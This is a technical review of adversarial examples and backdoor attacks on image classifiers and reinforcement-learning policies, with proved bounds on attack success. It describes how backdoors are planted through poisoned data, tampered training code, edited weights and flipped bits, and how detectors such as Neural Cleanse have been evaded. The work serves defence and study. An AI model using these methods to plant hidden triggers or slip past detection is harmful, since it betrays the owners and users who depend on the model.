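# Adversarial examples, backdoor attacks, and proved bounds on the performance of backdoored policies

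## Two attacks, classifiers and policies

Adversarial examples and backdoors are two ways an attacker can make a machine-learning model err. An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small change, computed after training, that leads the model to a wrong output. It exploits a weakness that honest training leaves as a side effect. A backdoor is instead a behaviour that an attacker plants in the model before its owner uses it, and it appears only when an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. A model open to either attack can do well on every ordinary test.

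Most defences against both attacks are supported only by experiments, and stronger attacks have broken many of them. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) observed that the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the security proofs that modern cryptography often has. A smaller body of work proves bounds on the damage that any attack in a stated set can do. This report focuses mainly on models that act over many steps, such as driving systems or game-playing programs, where one bad action can spoil everything that follows.

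### Classifiers and adversarial perturbations

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier receives a list of pixel brightnesses, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network turns them into one score per label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, often millions of numbers that multiply the signals passing through it. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on labelled examples, measuring its error with a loss function (large when the true label gets a low score) and adjusting the weights step by step to reduce the total loss. The owner then tests the network on examples kept out of training. Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it labels correctly.

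A network can classify test images accurately and still misclassify images that are almost identical to them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013). They took an image x and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that made the network give x + r that label. One of their networks for reading handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%. Changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1, almost twice as large, caused no errors. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. Szegedy and his colleagues coined the name "adversarial examples", but NIST traces such attacks to theoretical work in 1988 and to spam filters in 2004, and credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a similar method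 in 2013.

The change r is an adversarial perturbation. Much of the later work fixes a limit ε in advance and looks for a harmful change within it, for instance one that moves no pixel by more than ε. A linear function shows why a tiny limit can suffice. If the output is a weighted sum of the pixels, the worst change moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the output shifts by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With an input of 28,224 numbers (four frames of 84 by 84 pixels), an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the output shifts by about 2.8. The fast gradient sign method treats a network as if it were linear near x and makes the same change. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) uses this method on inputs of the same shape.

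### A sticker on a stop sign

Poisoning means altering training data, labels or rewards to change what a model learns. The older form makes the model worse, which an owner who measures accuracy will usually notice. NIST dates the first such attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures of computer worms. A backdoor is much harder to notice because it barely changes the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

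The standard example is *BadNets* (August 2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg backdoored a detector that sorted US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied pictures of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and trained the network on the enlarged dataset. The resulting detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. That figure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but an owner who checked only the average would have accepted the model.

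The sticker did little harm by itself. An honest network still recognised 81.3% of the stop signs that carried the yellow square. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored network labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off afterwards.)

The practical difference between a backdoor and an adversarial perturbation is that a backdoor attacker can choose the trigger. A clean model's weights determine which perturbations will work on it, even for a universal perturbation, which works on most inputs. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a review by Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), stresses that a trigger can be almost anything. An attacker can therefore pick an object that looks innocent and that a camera will register from many angles. But the attacker has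 to reach the model before deployment and then reach its inputs as well.

### Three ways to plant a backdoor

Data poisoning requires the least from the attacker, who adds examples containing the trigger to a dataset that someone else will train on. The victim then creates the backdoor by training on that dataset as normal.

An attacker who controls the training run has more options. A firm that trains models for customers can alter the data, the loss function or the settings of the algorithm. Someone who writes a software library that the customers use can do the same to a degree. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) describes "code poisoning", in which a malicious training program produces a backdoored model even from a clean dataset.

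Their own attack takes the remaining route and edits the weights directly, without any training. They took a trained network and used about a hundred sample inputs to find neurons they could silence with little or no loss of accuracy. They increased the weights leading into some of these neurons until triggered and clean inputs produced almost completely separate activations. They then strengthened the connections from these neurons to the score of the label they wanted. Across four image datasets and four network designs, the attack had a success rate of at least 96% and reduced clean accuracy by about 3%.

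The way a backdoor gets in determines which defences the victim can use. According to *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), someone who has only taken in outside data can still clean the data, change the training procedure and repair the model, while someone who reaches an outside model only through an online interface can only process the inputs. The route also determines which theorems apply. A guarantee stated in terms of the number of poisoned training examples does not cover an attacker who edits weights, while a bound on the finished model's behaviour holds however the backdoor got there, provided that the model meets the bound's assumptions.

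### Policies and returns

Unlike a classifier's answers, a policy's actions affect the inputs it receives next. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ below 1. In Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the state is the position of everything on the screen, the actions are the paddle's moves and the rewards are points. A policy, written π, maps an observed state to a probability distribution over actions. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward.

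The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which each further step multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 100 here. This is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. It appears in many of the bounds because an error can keep reducing rewards for about that many steps.

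The occupancy distribution records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines the weight of state s as (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), where γ is the discount factor and t counts steps from 0. The weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, if a policy always starts in a state and never returns to it, that state has weight 0.1, and the first ten steps account for about 65% of the total weight. An attack that changes a policy's actions also changes its occupancy distribution, so the policy may end up in states it rarely met in training.

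Researchers attacked policies with adversarial perturbations before they tried backdoors. In February 2017, Huang and colleagues perturbed the screen images given to trained policies for four Atari games. Perturbations limited to ε = 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more in many cases. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, so changes this small disappear when the picture is saved. An attacker would have to alter the network's input directly.

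Backdoors in policies followed two years later, in two papers, each presented as the first. Yang, Iyer and colleagues published *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* in February 2019. They trained an agent with a memory to cross a small grid to a goal. When a coloured patch came into view for a single step, the agent turned towards a different goal chosen by the attacker and kept going after the patch had vanished.

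*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, March 2019) described a backdoor attack on policies for Atari games. The trigger was a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the top left corner of the screen. During training, the researchers stamped it on as few as 20,000 of 80 million states (0.025%), and on those states they replaced the game's reward with +1 for the action they wanted and −1 for any other. The trained policies took that action 99 to 100% of the time when the patch was present. In Breakout, a backdoored policy lost a life after 24 triggered states on average, while a normal policy shown the same patch lasted 723. Without the patch, the backdoored policy lasted 660 states and the normal one 613, but results varied so much between runs that this difference means little.

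The other two routes also work for policies. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) replaced the rollout buffer, the software component that stores an agent's recent experience during training, with a version that tampers with observations and rewards. Retraining from scratch with the same buffer does not remove this backdoor. In a separate attack, they edited the weights of trained policies without using any training data. They tested both attacks on six Atari games.

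### What a trigger changes

The patch in Breakout changes the policy's input but not the position of the ball or paddle. Most theory about backdoored policies, including the defence by Bharti and colleagues, likewise assumes that the trigger changes only the input. If the true state is s and the trigger adds δ, the policy draws its action from π(s + δ), but the reward and the next state depend on s and that action. The trigger can therefore lower the return only by changing the policy's actions.

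Work on adversarial perturbations uses the same setup. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) named it the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), and *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) keeps the condition that the adversary changes what the agent observes but not the transitions. A bound on how much false observations can reduce a policy's performance may therefore apply to both attacks. If the bound relies on a small ε, it becomes weak for a backdoor, because a trigger need not be small.

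Although a physical sticker alters the world, the theory treats it as a change of observation because it does not affect how the car moves or the ball bounces. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) distinguishes patch triggers from attacks in competitive games, where the trigger is a sequence of actions by an opponent. Those actions change the true state, so theorems about false observations do not cover them.

An attacker may control only part of what a real robot observes, which leaves fewer triggers to choose from than the simplest theory allows. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) studies this case with printed triggers on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, and reports a backdoor that outperformed earlier ones in this setting.

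### Four mathematical terms

The Lipschitz constant L of a model is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If a policy has L = 2 and a trigger moves the observation by a distance of 0.1, the action probabilities change by at most 0.2 in total. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper limit on its L. Szegedy and colleagues calculated limits between 2.75 and 11 for the eight main layers of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. The product of the eight is about 790,000, which is too large to guarantee much about the network's output. They pointed out that a large limit does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out.

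Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, and a covariance matrix lists the covariance of every pair of coordinates of a state. If a robot has two sensors whose readings always agree and each have variance 2, all four entries of their covariance matrix are 2.

An eigenvector of a covariance matrix is a direction along which the states vary independently of the other eigenvectors, and its eigenvalue is the variance along it. The robot's readings have variance 4 along the direction in which both rise and variance 0 along the one in which one rises and the other falls. A trigger that makes the sensors disagree moves the observation in a direction in which the readings never vary during clean operation, so ordinary testing would not reveal how the policy behaves there.

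The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way with two labels. Straight lines in a plane can split three points that form a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot split any set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. A class with a larger VC dimension can fit any labels, including ones an attacker has chosen, on a larger set of points.

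## When a trigger is an adversarial perturbation

Once a backdoored model is in use, its trigger is an adversarial perturbation, meaning a change to the input that makes a fixed model err. A guarantee against every perturbation up to some size therefore also covers triggers up to that size. The guarantee is easy to prove, but it is weak for the patches that most backdoor attacks have used.

### One notation for the attacks

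Let f(x; θ) be the label that a model with weights θ gives to an input x, let θ₀ be the weights of an honestly trained model, and let t be the label the attacker wants.

An attacker who makes an adversarial example cannot change the model's parameters θ₀. Given an input x, the attacker looks for a change δₓ no larger than ε such that f(x + δₓ; θ₀) equals the target label t, and repeats the search for each new input. A universal perturbation also leaves θ₀ fixed, but the same change v must work on most inputs. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, use the standard definition, in which f(x + v; θ₀) differs from f(x; θ₀) for at least a stated share of randomly drawn inputs. A backdoor attacker chooses the parameters θ before the owner deploys the model, and can choose the trigger δ along with them. The attacker needs f(x; θ) to be the true label on nearly all clean inputs and f(x + δ; θ) to be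 t on nearly all triggered ones.

Pang, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, wrote all of this as one problem:

min over θ near θ₀ of the average over target inputs x₀ of [ min over x within ε of x₀ of ℓ(x, t; θ) ]

The loss ℓ is small when the model gives x the label t. "Near" means that the two models' outputs differ little on average over a reference set of other inputs. If the attacker may not change the model and has one target input, the problem is to find an adversarial example. If ε = 0, the attacker can change only the model, so this is a poisoning attack without a trigger. If all target inputs must receive the same change and the same label, it is a backdoor attack. *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has a similar scheme. Its formula for adversarial examples contains only the clean weights and its formula for backdoors contains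 only the altered ones, while attacks that edit a trained model involve both.

Changing the input reduces what Pang and colleagues call fidelity, because the input may look altered. Changing the model reduces specificity, because the labels of other inputs may change as well. An attacker who accepts a small loss of one can avoid much of the loss of the other. In a test on traffic signs with a separate perturbation for each target, Pang and colleagues allowed 5% of the perturbation that an ordinary adversarial example needed. This removed more than 48% of the side effects of altering the model alone, although those side effects were already small (an accuracy loss of about 0.27%).

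Their explanation is geometric. To change the label of one input by changing the model, the attacker has to push the decision boundary out until it encloses that input, and every other input in the bulge changes label too. They model the bulge as a cap cut from a sphere in d dimensions. If a perturbation moves the input part of the way to the boundary, the cap can be shallower. The volume of a shallow cap is roughly proportional to its height raised to the power (d+1)/2, so in ten dimensions, halving the height removes about 98% of the volume.

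### From a certified radius to a limit on attack success

An input x is certified correct at radius r if the finished model gives x its true label and there is a proof that the model gives the same label to every input within distance r of x. Distance here is the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input's numbers. This definition applies no matter who trained the model.

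Suppose a trigger moves inputs by at most r, and take an input x whose true label is not t. If x is certified correct at radius r, then the triggered version of x lies within the certified distance. The model gives it the true label and the attack fails. The attack can succeed only on the other inputs, so

attack success rate ≤ 1 − share of inputs certified correct at radius r,

where both quantities refer to inputs outside class t.

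The proof also holds when the trigger varies from input to input. For a fixed model, a trigger can do no better than the best universal perturbation of its size, which can do no better than a separate search for each input. The certificates limit the success of all three. By the same inequality, an attacker can plant a trigger of size r that works 99% of the time only if at most 1% of the inputs outside class t are certifiable at that radius. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) stated the same conclusion in words, that a model certifiably robust to adversarial examples is also robust to equivalent backdoors.

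Such certificates for large image networks usually come from randomized smoothing. The owner makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on every copy and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that, with two classes, if the network gives the winning label to a share p of noisy copies, that label stays the same for every perturbation smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the bound is about 1.16.

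In the proof, the worst case among all networks with that value of p is a linear network whose decision boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. Its smoothed prediction changes exactly when the perturbation's length reaches σΦ⁻¹(p), and no other network's changes at a shorter length. The theorem therefore needs no assumption about the network and holds even if the network contains a backdoor. But it covers only the smoothed classifier, so an owner who computes the certificates and then deploys the network without smoothing has no guarantee.

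*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports recent certified shares for two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger images in 1,000 classes). Published shares count all classes together, so they need a correction. If class t makes up a share q of the inputs and the model certifies a share c overall, the uncertified inputs might all lie outside class t. Attack success is then at most (1 − c)/(1 − q).

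| Images | Largest trigger (ℓ2) | Certified correct | Limit on attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 57.5% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 45.3% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.25 | 17.8% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 6.7% | none |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 60.6% | 39% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 48.0% | 52% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 17.0% | 83% |

These networks were honestly trained, so a buyer would have to measure the share on the model they received, using clean inputs with trusted labels. Each certificate in the table also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because it is estimated from a finite sample of noise.

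The limits are loose for any trigger that is easy to see. According to Cohen and colleagues, a perturbation of size 1 can change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or 100 pixels by 25 steps each. Changing a 3-by-3-pixel patch of a colour image from black to white is a perturbation of size √27, about 5.2. Sun and colleagues' system certifies 3.1% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2.5, the largest they report for that dataset.

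More noise extends the certified radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On CIFAR-10, a standard smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labels 86.6% of unaltered images correctly and certifies none at radius 1. With σ = 1 it certifies 19.3% at that radius but labels only 48.0% of unaltered images correctly. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, that shows only that p is at least about 0.9993, so the certified radius at σ = 0.25 cannot exceed about 0.8. Sun and colleagues reduce the trade-off between radius and accuracy by using a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. They prove that the certificate holds as long as that choice stays constant around the image, and the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. Certifying one image with their method takes about 23 seconds on a single graphics card.

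### A backdoor with two weights

A linear classifier in the plane shows how a planted weight can bring the decision boundary closer to the clean data without changing how any clean input is classified. Suppose the classifier returns the sign of w·x, and all clean data lie on the first axis, with the positive class at (1, 0) and the negative class at (−1, 0). Honest training produces w = (1, 0), and an attacker replaces it with (1, 3).

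Both classifiers give (1, 0) the score 1 and (−1, 0) the score −1, because the second coordinate is always zero in clean data and its weight has no effect. But the distance from a point to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, and for (−1, 0) this falls from 1 to 1/√10, about 0.32. The trigger (0, 0.4) turns (−1, 0) into (−1, 0.4), whose score is −1 + 3 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the label flips. With the original weights, the score would still be −1.

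The inequality holds in both cases. At radius 0.4, the original classifier certifies every negative input, so no trigger of that size can work. The altered classifier certifies none, so the inequality allows an attack success rate of 100%, which the trigger achieves. The attacker could make the trigger arbitrarily small by planting a larger second weight, since (0, s) flips the label whenever that weight exceeds 1/s, but a weight that large always puts the boundary less than s away.

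Planting the weight does not reduce accuracy on clean data here, because clean data never vary along the second axis. Suppose instead that the second coordinate varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The altered classifier then mislabels about 4.8% of clean inputs, those whose second coordinate is more than a third of a unit from zero on the wrong side. The trigger flips about 63% of negative inputs. The classifier is certified at radius 0.4 on 33% of negative inputs, so a trigger of that size can flip at most 67%. This trigger falls slightly short of that limit because it points along the second axis rather than straight at the boundary.

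### Clean models have universal perturbations too

A high certified share rules out small triggers, but a low share does not show that anybody planted a backdoor. The honest classifier with weights (1, 0) also has a universal perturbation, since adding (1.1, 0) moves every negative input across the boundary. Gao and colleagues call a universal adversarial patch a "ghost" backdoor because it behaves like a trigger but exists in models nobody has tampered with.

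Researchers have sometimes confused adversarial perturbations with backdoor triggers. Wang and Zhao studied attacks on distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to copy the outputs of a large "teacher". One earlier attack, ADBA, optimises a trigger and trains a backdoored teacher to respond to it. When Wang and Zhao added ADBA's trigger to CIFAR-10 images, a clean teacher assigned 94.4% of them to the target class, compared with 97.6% for the backdoored teacher. Backdoor training had therefore added about three percentage points of attack success, while reducing accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 73.8%. But on a 50-class selection from ImageNet, ADBA's trigger redirected only 1.2% of images in the clean teacher and 90.1% in the backdoored one. Backdoor training there reduced clean accuracy from 74.1% to 27.3%.

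They propose testing a trigger on a clean model, where a genuine trigger should raise the share of inputs labelled t by no more than a small margin, typically 10 percentage points. Their own trigger passes, with 4.9% success on the clean CIFAR-10 teacher and 99.97% on the backdoored one. This is a sensible standard for researchers, who can train a clean model for comparison, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model usually has no clean model to test the trigger on.

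A defender in that position can look at the size of the perturbation instead. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) report in *Universal Soldier* that universal perturbations are smaller for backdoored models than for clean ones. Neural Cleanse, a detection method, likewise searches for a patch that makes the model give all images the same label, and treats a small patch as evidence of a backdoor. It has to ignore large patches because, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out, an attacker can find a large patch that works for any image classifier.

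They also defeated the search by training an ImageNet classifier, while planting a backdoor in it, to resist the patches that Neural Cleanse would find. The search then returned a larger patch than it did for a clean model, although the planted trigger still worked 99.94% of the time and accuracy had fallen by only 0.9 points. A failed search therefore can't rule out triggers it did not try, whereas a certificate covers every change within its radius, including those that the attacker has hidden from a search.

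### Triggers that no radius covers

Some triggers are large in ℓ2 distance although they look harmless. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov allow a trigger to be any transformation of the input, such as a flip or a change of colour, and mirroring a photograph may alter nearly every pixel. A real object placed in front of a camera can also change far more than a certificate allows. (Small changes raise the opposite difficulty when the label ought to change, as when a short stroke turns a handwritten 1 into a 7.)

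Other triggers require no change to the input, because they are features that some ordinary inputs already have. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this a semantic backdoor. One of their models rates every film review that contains a certain name as positive. Those reviews were not altered from a clean version, so there is no distance to compare with r. The model gets them wrong, and an owner could find the errors by testing on enough of them, but the attacker will choose a name that hardly ever appears in the test set.

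### Claimed differences

Li and colleagues argue in their survey that the two attacks differ in essence. They say adversarial attackers need some control over how the model is used but none over training, while backdoor attackers need the reverse. Control over training is too narrow a condition, because it leaves out attacks on finished weights. The survey describes one that planted a backdoor in an image classifier by flipping 84 bits out of the 88 million that stored its weights in memory. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov regard the usual pixel-pattern backdoor as a weaker version of a universal perturbation, since the backdoor requires access to both the model and its inputs, while the perturbation has the same effect without any change to the model. Such a perturbation may not even require access to the model under attack. For example, ADBA's trigger also redirected 95 to 96% of CIFAR-10 images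 in three small networks distilled from the clean teacher.

Li and colleagues note that an adversarial attacker must query the model repeatedly to compute a perturbation, which is often too slow for real-time use, whereas a backdoor attacker already knows the trigger. This is true when the attacker computes a new perturbation for each input. But an attacker can compute a universal perturbation once, in advance, and then add it to an image as quickly as a trigger. Backdoors can also take a long time to prepare. Wang and Zhao report that SCAR, another attack on distillation, takes 20.75 hours on a graphics card for one CIFAR-10 model.

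In the physical world, adversarial examples generally require an artificially generated object, such as a printed pattern, while a backdoor attacker can use a Post-it note as the trigger. However, Li and colleagues report that a slight change in the position or appearance of a fixed trigger can sharply reduce its success, which is why some defences shrink or flip each input. An attacker can prepare for such changes by varying the trigger during training, as Wang and Zhao did.

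Gao and colleagues add that triggers usually succeed much more often than universal patches, especially when the attacker wants a particular label. ADBA's 94.4% success rate on a clean network is an exception, but Wang and Zhao describe its perturbation as visually noticeable. The advantage of triggers is clearer when both the trigger and the perturbation must be small. A single pixel activates the backdoor that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted in an ImageNet model. They also backdoored a face-counting model so that a trigger makes it recognise particular people instead. An adversarial example can also make a network perform a different task, but the one they cite covers almost 90% of the image.

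According to Li and colleagues, adversarial examples arise because models and people respond to different things, while backdoors arise because networks can learn almost any association. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov see the attacks as more alike, because in both the input gains a feature that the model treats as evidence for a label, whether the attacker found that feature or planted it. The linear example supports their view. Clean data on the first axis leave the second weight undetermined, so a careless training run with no attacker could also have ended at (1, 3). The point (−1, 0.4) would then be an adversarial example, with the same weights and wrong label as in the backdoor case.

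Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) observe in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* that adversarial examples can be thought of as triggers, except that the attacker must find similar inputs rather than a model with similar outputs. In their definition, a backdoored function f* must disagree with the original function f at the trigger x*, but may disagree with it on at most a small share of inputs. The definition doesn't involve any distance between inputs, and x* is a whole input rather than a change to one. A certified radius therefore restricts such a backdoor only if x* happens to lie within that radius of an input the owner has certified.

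## What backdoored networks show under adversarial attack

A backdoored network has ordinary weaknesses as well as the planted one, so someone who searches it for adversarial examples without knowing the trigger might find either. Several experiments have tried to determine which one such a search finds by examining the network's internal activations and the labels it assigns to perturbed images.

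Most of them use projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in many small steps. Each step moves the image in a direction that increases the loss, then brings it back within the limit ε if it has gone past. An untargeted attack is meant to make the network output any wrong label, while a targeted attack is meant to produce a particular one.

### Adversarial examples in the target class

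Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. In a clean network, the resulting labels were spread almost evenly over the nine wrong classes, at about 11% each. They then tested networks with a WaNet backdoor, whose trigger warps the image slightly, and tried each of the ten classes as the attacker's target. Every time, more than 40% of the adversarial examples received the target label. They report the same tendency for other triggers and for two other image datasets. However, they adjusted the attack's settings for each kind of backdoor, which a defender who does not know the backdoor cannot do.

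They also compared activations in the last convolutional layer, just before the network computes its scores. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extended this comparison. For a WaNet backdoor on CIFAR-10, the backdoored network's adversarial examples were an average distance of 0.90 from triggered images and 2.64 from adversarial examples made on a clean network. For a BadNets patch, the distances were 0.97 and 2.09. The backdoored network's adversarial examples were closer to triggered images for all five triggers, both on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs.

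Both papers conjecture that backdoor training creates neurons that respond to the trigger, and that an adversarial attack tends to activate the same neurons. The distances are weak evidence for this, because images that a network assigns to the same class usually have similar activations in the last layers. Two sets of images assigned to the target class would therefore have similar activations there even if the network classified them using different features.

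A repair experiment gives better evidence that a backdoored network's adversarial examples resemble triggered images. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks on the networks' own adversarial examples, each labelled with its true class. If the resemblance holds, this training should break the link between the trigger and the target label. On CIFAR-10, using 5% of the clean training data, it reduced the success rate of the BadNets trigger from 100% to 1.1% and that of the WaNet trigger from 99.5% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. Fine-tuning on clean images instead reduced the success rates to 6.5% and 12.8%, respectively.

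### A theorem about linear classifiers

Niu and colleagues explain the resemblance with a theorem about logistic regression with K classes. They assume that all clean training images lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the image space, and that a linear classifier separates them perfectly with a margin τ. The trigger adds a fixed pattern P to an image, and the attacker adds it to ℓ training images from one class. The adversarial perturbation r must be small. If r_P is the part of r that points along P, their bound can be written as

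|r_P| / |r| ≥ k / √(k² + (1 + q)²), where k = √2 − 1 and q = √2 K / ((e^τ + K) ℓ|P|²).

More poisoned images, a stronger pattern or a larger margin would each reduce q and strengthen the bound. If clean images never vary along P, as in the classifier with two weights, the poisoned images alone determine the weights in that direction. The loss then changes quickly along P, so an attack that follows the loss gradient will move partly in that direction.

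They conclude that r is very similar to P, but the bound guarantees less than that. Even with q = 0, the right-hand side is only 0.38, so the perturbation and the trigger may be up to 67.5° apart. They are still much more closely aligned than chance would produce. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a random direction in that space typically has only about 2% of its length along P.

The theorem concerns directions in pixel space and does not give the share of adversarial examples that reach the target class. It also does not cover deep networks, or triggers such as WaNet's that do not add a fixed pattern. The only evidence for these cases is experimental.

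### Traps and detectors

A network's owner can plant a backdoor to attract adversarial attacks. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) called such backdoors "trapdoors" in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. An attacker who searches the network for an adversarial example tends to end up at a trapdoor, and the owner can then recognise the activations it produces. The defence resisted the strongest standard attacks they tried, but attacks aimed at trapdoors, which they worked on with an outside collaborator before the paper's final version, weakened it. The result shows that a planted weakness can attract a search, but owners design trapdoors to be easy to find, which someone planting a malicious backdoor has no reason to do.

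If adversarial examples and backdoor attacks disturb a network in similar ways, a detector built for one might also catch the other. In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied four adversarial-example detectors to backdoored inputs. They used images of handwritten digits, traffic signs and celebrities. The trigger was a small square, and for the celebrity photographs they also used a watermark spread over the picture. They measured each detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random malicious input a more suspicious score than a random normal one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

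One detector compares an input's activations in the last hidden layer with those of normal images that have the same predicted label. Its AUC on traffic signs was 0.80 for adversarial examples and 0.99 for triggered images. It was worse at detecting the watermark, with an AUC of 0.71. Across the four detectors and four backdoored models, the AUC was higher for triggered images than for adversarial examples in ten of sixteen comparisons.

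Another detector checks, layer by layer, which class an input's activations most resemble. Adversarial examples and inputs with a backdoor trigger both resemble their original class in the early layers and the wrong class in later ones, and Jin and colleagues could hardly tell the two apart by this method.

Adding a little random noise to the network's weights changed the labels of many adversarial examples. With much more noise, most normal images changed label too, but triggered images mostly kept theirs. The detector therefore works for backdoors only if it looks for unusually stable labels. Two other methods add noise to the input or smooth it, then check whether the label changes. They catch adversarial examples but failed on triggered images, because the labels of those images again mostly stayed the same.

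An ordinary adversarial example usually lies just across a decision boundary, whereas an input with a trigger lies well past it, because the attacker wants the trigger to work on every image. These tests compare malicious inputs with normal ones, so they show that adversarial examples and triggered inputs are both abnormal, but not that an adversarial attack on a backdoored network uses the backdoor.

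### When the attack misses the backdoor

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for the same untargeted attack. The experiments used ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks with four kinds of backdoor, and ran PGD for 20 steps with a limit of 8/255 per pixel. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the attack caused many errors, but the target class was among the least frequent labels it produced. With a WaNet backdoor, the network assigned only 1.03% of images to the target class.

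Their explanation is that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest decision boundary, and the backdoor region is "persistent but not near for most inputs". When they directed PGD at the target label with the same limit, it succeeded on 97 to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for three of the four backdoors. For the fourth, whose trigger is generated separately for each image, it succeeded on 22%.

A small calculation shows how a backdoor can attract untargeted attacks in one network and not in another. When the classifier with two weights is extended to several classes, the distance to the boundary with another class is the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. If the true class leads the target class by 4 points and a third class by 1 point, and both weight-vector differences have length 2, the boundary with the target class is at distance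 2 and the boundary with the third class is at distance 0.5.

An attacker now gives the target class an extra weight of 3 in a direction that clean images never use. The length of the weight difference rises to √(2² + 3²), about 3.6, and the distance to the target class falls from 2 to 1.1. A trigger of size 1.4 along the new direction works, since it adds 4.2 points to the target's score. But an untargeted attack still reaches the third class first, at distance 0.5. If the planted weight is 10 instead, the distance to the target class is 0.39, so the same attack reaches the target class first, through the backdoor.

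Trained networks show some of this dependence on the trigger. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied vision transformers, which split an image into patches and pass information between them. For each backdoored network, they averaged the difference in activations between triggered and clean versions of the same images, and called this average the backdoor direction. Removing it from the weights reduced attack success from 97.7% to 6.7% on average over 33 networks, while clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, so the networks rely on this direction for the backdoor.

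Karayalçin and colleagues then ran untargeted PGD, again with a limit of 8/255, and compared the resulting changes in activation with the backdoor direction. For two nearly invisible triggers, WaNet and BPP (which reduces the number of colours), the changes for adversarial examples that reached the target class were clearly aligned with the backdoor direction in the middle and later layers. For the BadNets patch, the alignment rose only in the last layers, and less strongly. They attribute this late rise mostly to the predicted label, which also affects the earlier feature distances. They suggest that PGD can exploit a faint trigger because the perturbation needed fits within the 8/255 limit, while a visible patch exceeds it.

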